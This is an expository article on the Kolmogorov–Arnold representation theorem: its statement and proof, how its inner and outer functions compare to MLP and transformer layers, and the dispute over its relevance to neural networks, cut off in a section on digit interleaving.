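# The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem and how neural networks decompose functions of several variables

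## What the theorem says, and which parts of a network it resembles

The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem is a result in mathematical analysis that every continuous function of several variables can be written exactly by adding and composing continuous functions of one variable. The Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved it in 1956 and 1957, in response to a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900. Mathematicians also call it the Kolmogorov superposition theorem.

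The representation has two stages. An inner map passes each input through functions of one variable and adds up the results. Outer functions then turn those sums into the output. Neural networks also build functions of many variables from simple pieces, and researchers have matched the inner map to the early parts of a network and the outer functions to the late parts. Whether trained networks break their tasks down this way is a separate question.

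### The statement

Let f be a continuous function of n inputs, with n at least 2 and each input between 0 and 1. Then

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ Φₖ(φₖ₁(x₁) + … + φₖₙ(xₙ)),

where k runs from 1 to 2n + 1. The φₖⱼ are the inner functions and the Φₖ the outer functions, all of them continuous and all of one variable. That makes n(2n + 1) inner functions and 2n + 1 outer ones, or 2n² + 3n + 1 in total, by the count in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026). For two inputs the total is fifteen, and the formula in full is

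f(x₁, x₂) = Φ₁(φ₁₁(x₁) + φ₁₂(x₂)) + Φ₂(φ₂₁(x₁) + φ₂₂(x₂)) + Φ₃(φ₃₁(x₁) + φ₃₂(x₂)) + Φ₄(φ₄₁(x₁) + φ₄₂(x₂)) + Φ₅(φ₅₁(x₁) + φ₅₂(x₂)).

Ismailov (2024) stresses in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* that the inner functions are universal, meaning that for each n, one fixed set works for every continuous f. Only the outer functions depend on f. For example, x₁ + x₂ and sin(x₁x₂) can be represented with the same ten inner functions by changing only the five outer ones. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the inner function as a "universal nonlinear reparameterization of the input". It also describes an early use of this universality by de Figueiredo, who in 1980 took an existing inner function from the mathematician David Sprecher and fitted only the outer function to data.

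Later mathematicians cut down the number of different functions. In the version that Morris (2020), in *Hilbert 13*, presents, a single outer function g replaces all the Φₖ:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ g(λ₁φₖ(x₁) + … + λₙφₖ(xₙ)).

This version still has 2n + 1 terms, but it applies each φₖ to every input and multiplies the results by fixed weights λ₁, …, λₙ to distinguish the inputs. For n = 2, λ₁ can be 1 and λ₂ an irrational number; *Dessert* (Bar-Natan, 2009) uses (√5 − 1)/2. If both weights were 1, swapping x₁ and x₂ would leave every sum unchanged, so the formula could not represent x₁ − x₂. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) quotes a version that also has only one inner function, applied to shifted copies of each input. That version needs only two functions of one variable and some constants, and only g depends on f. The smallest number of terms that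 works for every f is still 2n + 1, though many individual functions need fewer.

Papers on neural networks often use a more compact notation. Stack the inner functions into one vector, φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ₂ₙ₊₁(x)), and the formula becomes

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ψ(λ₁φ(x₁) + … + λₙφ(xₙ)),

or ψ(Σλᵢφ(xᵢ)) for short. Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, work with this vector form. It hides something, because ψ is again a function of several variables. It takes a vector of 2n + 1 numbers, which is more than the n inputs one started with. In the theorem ψ has a very restricted shape: it applies g to each entry separately and adds. Without that restriction the form can become empty. Suppose each input may have its own embedding, and send x₁ to (x₁, 0) and x₂ to (0, x₂). The sum is (x₁, x₂), and ψ = f completes a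 "decomposition" that has simplified nothing. A network that encodes its inputs, adds the codes and decodes the sum therefore has the vector form, but it need not have outer functions of one variable.

A popular summary of the theorem, that addition is the only true function of several variables, is correct, but the classical theorem alone does not prove it. Ismailov objects that the classical theorem covers only continuous functions, and division, for example, is not continuous. A later theorem of his extends the formula to discontinuous functions, with the same inner functions and with outer functions that are discontinuous when the target function is. The classical theorem holds on a closed cube, and also on any closed and bounded set, because a continuous function on such a set extends continuously to a cube around it.

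Hilbert's thirteenth problem concerns the general seventh-degree equation, which algebraists can reduce to x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0. The solution x depends on the three coefficients a, b and c, and Hilbert conjectured that no combination of continuous functions of two variables could express it. In Morris's account, Kolmogorov showed in 1956 that every continuous function of more than three variables can be built from continuous functions of three. Arnold, then 19, lowered three to two in 1957, which refuted the conjecture, and Kolmogorov soon needed only addition and functions of one variable. *Adversarial KA* (2025) describes Hilbert's question, in modern language, as one about the expressivity of neural networks, meaning the range of functions that a given design can compute. These results settled only the continuous form of the problem. Many mathematicians think Hilbert meant algebraic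 functions, and that form was still open when Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Resurrect Hilbert’s 13th Problem* (2021) appeared.

### Two ways to write a product

Multiplication looks like an operation that needs both of its inputs at once. For positive x and y, however,

xy = exp(log x + log y).

The product xy can be written as exp(log x + log y), with the logarithm as the inner function and the exponential as the outer function, applied to a single sum. With x = 3 and y = 4, the logarithms are about 1.099 and 1.386, their sum is 2.485, and the exponential of that is 12. The formula does not cover the whole unit square, because the logarithm is undefined at zero. Morris avoids this by writing xy as (x + 1)(y + 1) − (x + ½) − (y + ½) and taking logarithms only of x + 1 and y + 1.

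A second formula uses squares and holds for all real numbers:

xy = ½((x + y)² − (x² + y²)).

Here φ(x) = (x, x²), and ψ(u, v) = ½(u² − v). The inputs 3 and 4 become (3, 9) and (4, 16), which add to (7, 25), and ψ(7, 25) = ½(49 − 25) is again 12. Although ψ takes two numbers, it is the sum of ½u² and −½v, which each depend on only one of them, so this also fits the original formula, with two terms instead of five.

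Park and colleagues use this pair of formulas to show that a representation need not be unique. One formula encodes each input as a single number, using logarithms, while the other uses two numbers per input and relies on squares. Neither encoding is the universal inner map, since each is specific to multiplication. Even a single vector representation yields infinitely many others, because one can multiply φ by any invertible matrix and build the inverse into ψ. One therefore cannot use the theorem to predict which encoding a network that multiplies will use. Logarithms in one network and squares in another would both be legitimate decompositions, and neither finding would be evidence for or against the theorem.

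### Exact representation and approximation

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a function of one variable, the activation function. A network made only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the layers between input and output are its hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the error on examples, but normally leaves the activation function unchanged.

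The best-known theoretical result about these networks is the universal approximation theorem. An MLP with one hidden layer of m neurons computes

c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where σ is the activation function and w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. Take any continuous function on a closed and bounded set and any tolerance ε > 0. For some m and some choice of weights, the network's output is within ε of the function at every point. Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved that a continuous σ has this property exactly when it is not a polynomial.

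The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem represents a continuous function exactly, while universal approximation only guarantees a network within some error ε of it. An MLP uses the same activation function for every target and may need more neurons as ε shrinks. The Kolmogorov–Arnold formula always has 2n + 1 terms for a function of n variables, but its outer functions change with the target and may be very irregular. This irregularity is the main reason to doubt that the theorem matters for networks.

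A network with a fixed number of neurons can also approximate every continuous function to arbitrary accuracy, if its activation function is specially built. Ismailov reports that with two or more inputs, no single hidden layer of fixed size is enough, but two hidden layers are, with as few as 3n + 2 neurons. A related construction in the same paper shows how such an activation function can work. It places all the polynomials with rational coefficients one after another along the number line and joins them smoothly into one function. For any continuous function on an interval, one of these polynomials lies close to it, so the network can approximate the function by shifting the input to that polynomial's stretch of the line. The activation function then contains the complexity, much as g does in the exact theorem.

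An ordinary MLP with one hidden layer has the shape of the Kolmogorov–Arnold formula, if the formula can have any number of terms. Ismailov (2026), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, gets the MLP from the formula by making every inner function a straight line, φₖⱼ(t) = wₖⱼt + βₖⱼ, and every outer function a multiple of the activation function, cₖσ(t). The constants βₖⱼ add up to the neuron's bias, bₖ. Schmidt-Hieber points out that sums of one-variable functions of w·x cannot represent all continuous functions exactly, even when those functions can be chosen freely, so the exact theorem depends on nonlinear inner functions.

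### Matching the stages to a network

Ismailov writes the classical formula as a network with two hidden layers. The first has n(2n + 1) neurons, each applying one inner function to one input. Each of the 2n + 1 neurons in the second layer adds n of those values and applies an outer function, and the output neuron adds the results. For two inputs, the layers have ten and five neurons. The network differs from a standard MLP because its neurons have different activation functions, and those in the second layer depend on the target function. Schmidt-Hieber finds it more natural to compare the theorem with a deep network in which most layers approximate the inner map and only the last part computes the outer function.

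The other comparison is with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are units such as word fragments or, in arithmetic experiments, whole numbers. Each token has an embedding, a vector that training adjusts. Attention then mixes information between positions. It gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in the sequence, and the weights also depend on those tokens (Halverson 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*). A transformer block consists of an attention layer and a small MLP that acts on each position separately. After the last block, a classifier converts a vector into scores for the possible answers.

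Park and colleagues divide the vector form into three operations: φ encodes each input, a weighted sum combines the codes, and ψ computes the output from the combined codes. They match these to the embedding, the transformer blocks and the classifier, respectively. They call a transformer block a "decoder block", which can be confusing because the decoder in the theorem is ψ, which they match to the classifier.

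| In the theorem | In an MLP | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Inner map φ | First hidden layer, or most layers of a deep network | Embedding |
| Sum Σλᵢφ(xᵢ) | Weighted sums between layers | Transformer blocks, as the mixing step |
| Outer function ψ | Remaining layers, as decoder | Classifier, as decoder |

The middle row is the weakest match for transformers. The λᵢ in the theorem are constants, whereas attention weights change with the input and the MLP inside each block is nonlinear, so a block can do far more than add. Park and colleagues expect it to behave like a sum because the embeddings in their trained networks look like those their formulas require, which is indirect evidence about the block itself.

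The inner map also matches the embedding less closely than the table suggests. In the theorem, one inner map works for every target function, but Park and colleagues let the embedding depend on the function and write separate embeddings for addition and multiplication. Training on a single task does not push a network toward a universal encoding. The sizes also differ. For two inputs, the theorem needs five numbers per input, while their transformers use embeddings of 256 numbers.

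The theorem also has nothing to do with training. It guarantees that suitable functions exist but doesn't specify which to use, so in practice, as *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* notes, one has to learn them from data. Halverson makes a similar point about universal approximation. Good weights may exist, but gradient descent, the standard method of improving weights in small steps, is not guaranteed to find them. The theorem holds for every continuous function, including those that a network fails to learn. When a network does compute f, an exact representation of f exists regardless of how the network works internally, so one has to examine the network to find out whether it uses anything like it.

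## How the proof works

The formula alone gives no idea of where its inner and outer functions come from. The proof builds them step by step, and the construction has a distinctive pattern that one can look for in a trained network. Mathematicians have shortened Kolmogorov's argument of 1957 considerably. Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Stability*, give a clear modern version for two inputs and five sums. It uses the version with a single outer function g:

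f(x, y) = Σₖ g(φₖ(x) + √2·φₖ(y)), with k from 1 to 5.

### Five staggered staircases

Suppose the graph of a function φ looks like a staircase, flat on most of the interval from 0 to 1 and climbing only in narrow gaps. If x and y both lie on flat parts, φ(x) + √2·φ(y) stays the same when either of them moves a little. The square of possible inputs therefore splits into cells where this sum is constant, with strips between them. Actor and Knepley (2017) write in *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* that Arnold called such an arrangement a town because it looks like city blocks with roads between them.

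If the gaps take up 1% of the interval, the blocks cover about 98% of the square. Bar-Natan begins the proof by matching f on the blocks, to any accuracy, with one staircase and one outer function. On the roads between the blocks, the sum φ(x) + √2·φ(y) changes from one block's value to another's, and g(φ(x) + √2·φ(y)) may be far from f. Narrower gaps make the roads thinner but never remove them, so the proof uses five staircases with their gaps in different places.

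Morris illustrates the arrangement by cutting the interval into ten pieces:

| Staircase | Gaps | Flat intervals |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 0–0.1, 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.5, 0.6–1 |
| φ₂ | 0.1–0.2, 0.6–0.7 | 0–0.1, 0.2–0.6, 0.7–1 |
| φ₃ | 0.2–0.3, 0.7–0.8 | 0–0.2, 0.3–0.7, 0.8–1 |
| φ₄ | 0.3–0.4, 0.8–0.9 | 0–0.3, 0.4–0.8, 0.9–1 |
| φ₅ | 0.4–0.5, 0.9–1 | 0–0.4, 0.5–0.9 |

Each piece is a gap for exactly one of the five staircases. At the point x = 0.55, y = 0.23, for example, 0.55 falls in a gap of φ₁ and 0.23 in a gap of φ₃, so the sums for φ₂, φ₄ and φ₅ are flat there. At every point in the square, each input falls in a gap of at most one staircase, so at least three of the five sums are flat.

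Every flat interval on every staircase gets its own rational height. A cell where x has height p and y has height q then has the value p + √2·q, which serves as its address. For example, heights of 0.3 and 0.7 give about 1.290, and swapping them gives about 1.124. No two cells have the same address, because √2 is irrational and so p + √2·q = p′ + √2·q′ only if p = p′ and q = q′. The ten-piece example has 35 cells and so 35 addresses. One can choose the value of g freely at each address and use the same g in all five sums.

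### Guessing the outer function and correcting it

Nothing so far depends on the target function f. Scale f so that its largest absolute value is 1, and cut the interval into enough pieces that f varies by less than a small number α within each cell. Pick a point in each cell, and let g at that cell's address equal one third of f at that point. Join these values with straight lines between addresses. The absolute value of g then never exceeds 1/3.

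At any point of the square, three flat sums each contribute about f/3, so together they approximate f to within α. The other two sums may be on a road, where each can contribute anything between −1/3 and 1/3. The total error is therefore less than 2/3 + α.

Suppose f is 0.6 at the point (0.55, 0.23). The second, fourth and fifth sums contribute about 0.2 each. The first and third could together add anything from −0.67 to 0.67, so the formula's output lies between −0.07 and 1.27. The largest error anywhere in the square has fallen from 1 to about 2/3, but the approximation is still poor. At a point where f is 0, the formula can be off by 2/3, whereas outputting 0 would have been exact.

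The proof then repeats this step, which Bar-Natan compares to correcting artillery fire after seeing how far off each shot was. It subtracts the approximation from f, treats the remaining error as a new target, and finds a second outer function for it in the same way. Because the new target is at most about 2/3 in size, the second outer function is at most about 2/9. After r rounds the error is about (2/3)ʳ of the original size, ignoring α, which can be as small as one likes. Ten rounds leave about 1.7%, and twenty about 0.03%. Any finite number of rounds normally leaves some error, but the corrections to g shrink at the same rate as the error, so their infinite sum is a continuous function that represents f exactly.

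The guess can be rough. Morris uses only the sign of f, setting g to 1/7 at the address of a cell where f is positive throughout and to −1/7 where f is negative throughout. Each round then multiplies the error by at most 8/9, so up to 31% can remain after ten rounds, but the error tends to zero. *Le théorème de représentation de Kolmogorov*, French notes on a proof by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Kahane, uses the average of f over each cell, multiplied by a number smaller than 1/3. With five sums, a guess of c·f leaves at most about 1 − c of the error for any c up to 1/3, so this bound is smallest at c = 1/3.

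### Why the flat sums must be in the majority

Morris's rule makes it easy to see why three flat sums out of five are enough. Where f is 1, the three flat sums contribute 3/7 toward the target and the other two can take away at most 2/7, so the output moves at least 1/7 of the way there. With only four sums, just two might be flat, and the other two could cancel them completely.

For n inputs and m sums, each input can put at most one sum on a road. At least m − n sums are therefore flat, and at most n are not. If the guess is f/(m − n) on each flat cell, the flat sums reproduce f and the others add an error of at most n/(m − n), plus the small term for the variation of f within cells. That fraction is below 1 only when m is greater than 2n. The smallest such m is 2n + 1, for which the fraction is n/(n + 1). Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow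 MLPs*, explain the theorem's 2n + 1 by this majority condition. They add that the scheme converges faster with more sums. For two inputs, the numbers are:

| Number of sums m | Sums sure to be flat | Error factor per round | Error left after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 2/3 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 1/2 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 5 | 2/5 | 0.01% |

With the minimum number of sums, the process slows as the number of inputs grows. For ten inputs and 21 sums, the factor is 10/11, and 39% of the original error remains after ten rounds. Bringing the factor back to 2/3 requires 25 sums.

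The majority count shows only that this argument fails with fewer than 2n + 1 sums, but another obstacle affects any proof. If two different points have the same values in all the inner sums, any outer functions give them the same output, so the formula cannot represent a function that differs between them. *Formalizing a Lipschitz continuous version of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem* credits Kahane with showing that, with fewer than 2n + 1 sums, almost every inner map has such collisions. Similarly, if a curve in the plane crosses itself, a small nudge usually moves the crossing without removing it, while in three dimensions a small nudge pulls the strands apart. A few exceptional inner maps avoid collisions with fewer sums. Proving that these fail too takes dimension theory, and Morris points to a fairly short proof by Michael Levin.

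### From staircases to a fixed inner map

The argument so far is incomplete. The outer function from the first round has many sharp bends, so the remaining error usually varies faster than f did, and the second round needs smaller cells. But the inner functions must stay the same in every round and for every f. A staircase with steps of one size gives cells of only one size, so the proof needs inner functions that resemble staircases at every scale.

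Kolmogorov obtained the inner functions as limits. He started with coarse staircases, broke each step into smaller steps, and continued indefinitely. Later refinements can undo the separation of the coarser cells. Actor and Knepley give an example using staircases whose step heights follow a straight line. At every finite stage, all the cells have different addresses. As the steps shrink, though, the staircases converge to the line itself, and the inner sum becomes x + √2·y. The points (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.354) lie in different cells of the first grid, but this sum is 0.5 for both, after rounding. Straight-line inner functions therefore cannot work for all f.

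Feng and Gartside (2009), in *On Hilbert's 13th Problem*, prevent this by leaving room between addresses. They make the step heights fractions with a prime denominator, using a different prime for each input. With 13 for x and 17 for y, every address is a multiple of 1/221, so different addresses are at least 1/221 apart. They then limit the total rise in each inner function from all later refinements to ε, where 2ε is less than 1/221. In the limit, each cell's values fill part of a short interval that begins at its old address, and the intervals for different cells do not overlap. The outer function can be constant on each interval, so the error estimate needs almost no change.

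A finite-stage staircase and the limiting function can therefore look quite different. Morris notes that one can choose all the limiting functions to be strictly increasing, so that they have no flat steps. *Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019), a textbook in Portuguese, includes an exercise to prove that strictly increasing functions are typical among functions that never decrease. The limiting functions are still rough. Schmidt-Hieber compares the inner functions with the Cantor function, which is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere.

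### Almost any inner map will do

Kahane found a way to skip the explicit refinements, and Dzhenzher and Freedman build on it. Five inner functions "serve" a target if some outer function of limited size reduces the error by the required factor in one round. For any one target and any five continuous functions, the staircase argument gives five functions that serve the target and are as close as desired to the originals. It does this by replacing each original function with a staircase that follows it closely. If five functions serve the target, any five sufficiently close to them also do, because a small change in the inner sums changes the output only a little.

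The sets of five functions that serve a given target form an open and dense set. Some infinite lists of targets, such as suitably scaled polynomials with rational coefficients, come arbitrarily close to every continuous function of size 1. For such a list, the Baire category theorem guarantees that some choice of five functions lies in all the corresponding open dense sets and so serves every target on the list. These five functions also serve every other target, though slightly less well, because some target on the list is close to it. Dzhenzher and Freedman obtain any factor above 5/6 this way. The direct estimate gives 2/3, but any factor below 1 is enough. The error remaining after each round is another target, so the same five inner functions work in every round.

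Many inner maps work, and they are dense among the possible choices. Mathematicians also call them generic, which here means that the exceptions form a small set in a precise topological sense, not a probabilistic one. One could start with five copies of the function φ(x) = x, or with five sine waves, and changes too small to see on a graph would produce an inner map that works for every continuous f. Only the fine texture of the inner map matters, and its large-scale shape is almost arbitrary. The map contains no information about the target f.

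Dzhenzher and Freedman test how far this freedom goes by imagining an adversary who interferes with the hidden layer. The five inner functions send x and y to two points in five-dimensional space. Before the weighted sum, the adversary applies the same continuous, reversible distortion to both points. One may then choose a new outer function, knowing the distortion, but may not change the inner functions. They prove that for any countable list of distortions, a single set of inner functions works for every distortion on the list. They have not settled whether the result extends to continuous families of distortions, because the outer functions might become steeper without limit across the family.

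The order of operations matters because an adversary who acts after the sum can choose a distortion that undoes the inner map's preparation, leaving only x and y, with zeros in the other three places. The formula then reduces to a function of x plus a function of y, which cannot equal xy. For any such sum, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but for xy these totals are 1 and 0.

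### Freedman's argument about learning

In *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning* (October 2024), the mathematician Michael Freedman argues that the theorem's proof may teach more about neural networks than its statement does. He agrees with the usual objection that the theorem's functions are too irregular to train, but thinks it misses a more important point, which is how the proof divides the work into two stages. The first stage prepares the data without using the target, and the second solves the task by repeated correction. He likens these corrections to residual networks, in which each layer adds an adjustment to its input.

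Freedman writes of trained networks, "I wonder if a similar division of labor occurs" between their early and late stages. As support, he mentions an observation that training often changes the early layers of a randomly initialized network only slightly. This is consistent with a first stage that depends more on a suitable texture than on information about the task, but it is far from showing that the texture is the one in the proof.

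Freedman also describes a pattern to look for in the Jacobian of the inner map, the matrix of partial derivatives that shows how each of the five sums responds to a small change in x or y. With the finite-stage staircases above, at the point (0.55, 0.23), the first sum responds only to x and the third only to y. The other three do not respond, so their rows are zero. Of the ten possible pairs of rows, only the first and third give a nonzero determinant. Such a determinant is called a minor, and Freedman calls the pattern minor concentration. At other points, different rows are zero. He states that the pattern survives in the limit for inner functions of bounded steepness, wherever their derivatives exist. He and Mulligan later measured it in small trained networks.

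Even if trained networks show the pattern, the proof would be only an analogy for how they learn, because its iteration is not gradient descent. The proof fixes the inner map before the target function is chosen, whereas gradient descent normally adjusts all the layers together to reduce the error on the task. De Figueiredo's procedure, which fits only the outer function, is a closer practical counterpart to the proof.

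The second stage also differs from training, because it takes the target's value in every cell and builds a fraction of it directly into g. With 1,000 pieces per input, two inputs already give about 200,000 cells. Training uses only a limited set of examples, and each step changes weights that affect the network's output at many points at once. No theorem guarantees that the network's largest error will fall by a third in each round, or at all.

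Because of genericity, almost any inner map works after a tiny change, so the proof also cannot explain why a network develops one large-scale encoding rather than another. Freedman and Mulligan accept this. They think training involves both large rearrangements of the data and fine patterning, and that the theorem bears only on the fine patterning.

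## Rough functions and the dispute over the theorem's relevance

In 1987 the neural network researcher Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that Kolmogorov's formula has the shape of a network with a few layers. He suggested it could help explain what such networks can do, though he also wrote that it proves only that a suitable network exists and doesn't show how to build one. Two years later Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio, then at MIT, replied with a note, calling the theorem irrelevant in its title. The argument that followed is about what networks can compute or approximate, so it bears only indirectly on what training produces.

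### The case against the theorem

Poggio and Girosi (1989) set out their case in a longer memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, which treats learning as estimating a function from examples. The network has to give sensible outputs for inputs it has not seen, and small errors in the inputs should not change the output much, so they infer that its units must compute reasonably smooth functions. The inner functions in Kolmogorov's theorem are very rough, and Poggio and Girosi compare them to hashing functions, which programs use to scatter similar items across unrelated addresses. The comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because the inner functions are continuous and can be increasing.

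A computer also needs more binary digits to store a rougher function to a given accuracy, so Poggio and Girosi expect an implementation with finite precision to be very inaccurate.

Poggio and Girosi have a separate objection to the outer functions. Useful networks consist of fixed units with adjustable parameters, and training changes only the parameters. In Kolmogorov's formula, the shape of the outer function g changes with the target f, and the theorem gives no finite list of parameters that describes g. They add that g takes at least as many bits to describe as f does. The inner functions are the same for every target, so all the information about f has to be in g. Learning g from examples therefore has no advantage over learning f directly.

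They were less sure whether g has to be rough. They wrote that little seemed to be known about this, and that g might or might not be smooth even when f is differentiable.

Their conclusion is narrower than the note's title. They call a stable and usable exact representation "hopeless", but they say the roughness results do not rule out approximation, and they cite the new proofs that networks with one or two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function.

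### How smooth the functions can be

The mathematics behind the objection comes mainly from Anatoli Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin. In their strongest result, quoted by Actor and Knepley, one fixes any finite number of continuously differentiable inner sums and allows any continuous outer functions. The functions built this way exclude at least one polynomial. They form a nowhere dense set, so some continuous functions cannot even be approximated closely. Adding more terms does not help if one chooses them before knowing the target function.

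A rough intuition is that, near any given point, a differentiable inner sum is close to a weighted sum ax + by. One-variable functions of a few fixed weighted sums cannot represent every continuous function, so a formula with smooth inner functions has the same limitation. The identity xy = exp(log x + log y) is not a counterexample, because the logarithm is not an inner function that works for every continuous function.

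Vitushkin had proved a different result in 1954, which applies even when one can choose every function to suit the target. Some continuously differentiable functions of two variables are not compositions of addition and continuously differentiable functions of one variable, however deeply one nests them. A network with a smooth activation function is a composition of this kind, so no such network of finite size can compute these functions exactly. This matters little in practice, where a good approximation is enough.

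The inner functions can still be much smoother than Kolmogorov's. A function φ is Lipschitz if |φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ L|s − t| for some constant L, which limits its steepness but allows corners. In 1967 Buma Fridman showed that the universal inner functions can be Lipschitz with L = 1. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* states that any further smoothing destroys the exact representation.

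Algorithms for computing such functions came much later. David Sprecher published one for an inner function in the 1990s. According to Ismayilova and Ismailov's *On the Kolmogorov neural networks* (2023), Mario Köppen later found that this function was neither continuous nor increasing and proposed a correction, and Jürgen Braun and Michael Griebel then proved that the corrected version works. The corrected function is not Lipschitz. It satisfies only a weaker bound, in which |φ(s) − φ(t)| is at most a constant times |s − t| to the power 0.39. If the constant is 1, a change of 0.001 in an input can change φ by as much as 0.07. Actor and Knepley gave the first algorithm for a Lipschitz inner function in 2017. It repeatedly splits the longest flat intervals while keeping the steepest slope at stage j at 1 − 2⁻ʲ, so the slope never exceeds 1.

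With Fridman's functions, a change of 0.001 in an input changes each inner function by at most 0.001. This removes much of the concern about noise in the inner functions, but the outer functions can still be rough. Vitushkin measured the simplicity of a class of functions by dividing its degree of smoothness by the number of variables. He proved that functions with a low ratio cannot all be built from functions with a higher one. Lipschitz functions have smoothness 1, so their ratio is 1/2 for two variables and 1 for one variable. Therefore, some Lipschitz functions of two variables cannot be represented using inner and outer functions that are all Lipschitz.

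A counting argument makes this plausible. At a resolution of 0.01, the unit square has 10,000 cells, and a Lipschitz function can go slightly up or down from each cell to the next. Five Lipschitz outer functions on intervals of length 1 have only about 500 such choices in total. The inner functions add no choices because they are the same for every target, so the outer functions have to vary much faster than f. This partly resolves Poggio and Girosi's uncertainty about g, since for some well-behaved targets, g and the inner functions cannot all be as well behaved as the target.

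### Kurkova's reply

Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered both objections by settling for approximation instead of exact equality. Mathematicians usually construct very rough functions as limits of smooth ones, and Kolmogorov's functions are limits of staircase-like functions. If an approximation is enough, the construction can stop after finitely many steps.

Her building block is the sigmoid σ, a function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. A steep sigmoid looks like a single step, and a sum

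a₁σ(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₖσ(bₖx + cₖ)

can come as close as one likes to a staircase with k steps. Kurkova observed that the proof needs only one property of its functions. They must take prescribed values on finitely many intervals, and elsewhere they can do anything as long as they stay bounded. Sums of sigmoids can do this approximately, both for the inner functions and for the outer one.

Combining the sums gives an ordinary MLP with two hidden layers. The sigmoids in the first layer form the inner staircases. Weighted sums of these staircases feed the second layer, whose sigmoids form the outer function. All the units are now smooth if σ is, and the outer function depends on f only through finitely many weights.

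Kurkova (1992), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks*, calculated that with n inputs and m staggered staircases, nm(m + 1) units in the first hidden layer and m²(m + 1)ⁿ in the second are enough. The number m must be large enough that the flat sums far outweigh the others and f varies little within each box of the grid.

Suppose f has two inputs and a largest absolute value of 1, and never changes by more than the larger of the changes in its inputs. For an error below 0.1, Kurkova's conditions require m = 41, which gives 3,444 units in the first hidden layer and 2,965,284 in the second. With ten inputs, m must be at least 111, and the second layer has more than 10²⁴ units. The second layer grows so quickly because the outer function needs a separate step for each box, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Kurkova called the very large bounds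 unsurprising for general functions and hoped for better ones in special cases.

Kurkova's reply gives up exactness, and its inner staircases are not universal in Kolmogorov's sense. One set of hidden weights works to a given accuracy for all functions below a given size and rate of variation, but a smaller error or a faster-varying target needs a new set. Vitushkin and Henkin's result means that this limitation cannot be avoided with differentiable functions.

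Kurkova also acknowledged that the theorem isn't needed to show that networks can approximate every continuous function. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi and others had already proved this for networks with a single hidden layer. Their proofs rely on abstract theorems and don't give the number of units a network needs, whereas Kolmogorov's method gives an explicit network whose units one can count. She left open whether a second hidden layer can reduce the total number of units.

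Kurkova's network has the advantage that only the output weights depend on the individual target function, so they can be learned by linear regression. But Poggio and Girosi's point about information still applies, because f is now described by a long list of output weights instead of a rough function, and the list is long for the same reason that the function was rough. The two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics. Both think that the exact theorem does not describe a practical network, but Kurkova claims that its proof is still a good way to design approximations.

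Later authors have continued to trade exactness for smoothness. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness*, construct inner and outer functions with continuous second derivatives. With N terms, the error for a Lipschitz target is at most a constant times 1/N. All the inner functions are shifted copies of one strictly increasing function, so they have no flat steps on which nearby inputs become indistinguishable.

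The roughness reappears as N grows. In the example Song and colleagues plot, N = 5 and the inner function has a largest slope of about 2.3 and a largest second derivative of about 45. With N = 100, the same formulas give a largest slope of about 1.9 but a largest second derivative of about 590. The inner functions are all smooth, but they bend more sharply as the approximation improves. Song and colleagues find a related error in an earlier construction by Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh. Its functions have to climb within gaps of width about 1/N², so their derivatives grow quickly, although Igelnik and Parikh claimed that they stay bounded for all N.

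### Packing the inputs into one number

Schmidt-Hieber addresses the problem of the outer function, which in the classical theorem can vary wildly even when f is smooth. He starts with a space-filling curve, which passes through every point of a square. If such a curve visited each point only once, the distance travelled along it would identify the point, and any function of two variables could be written as a function of that distance. But a continuous curve that fills the square has to visit some points more than once, so Schmidt-Hieber gives up the continuity of the inner function.

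The simplest version interleaves digits. The inputs 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, which takes its first and third digits from one input and its second and fourth from the other. This looks like an operation on both inputs at once, but addition is enough. Let ψ move the decimal point one place to the right and put a zero after each digit, so that ψ(0.12) = 1.02 and ψ(0.34) = 3.04. Then

ψ(0.12)/10 + ψ(0.34)/100 = 0.102 + 0.0304 = 0.1324.

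The outer function g separates the digits again and returns f(0.12, 0.34). The representation needs only one sum and one outer function, and it works for every f, continuous or not.

Its outer function g is very irregular, though. For example, when f(x, y) = y, g drops from 1 to 0 at the code 0.2, even though f is simple. A code just below 0.2 starts with 0.1999, so x is close to 0.2 and y is close to 1, while the code 0.2 itself stands for x = 0.2 and y = 0. Either x or y jumps in a similar way at every other code with finitely many digits.

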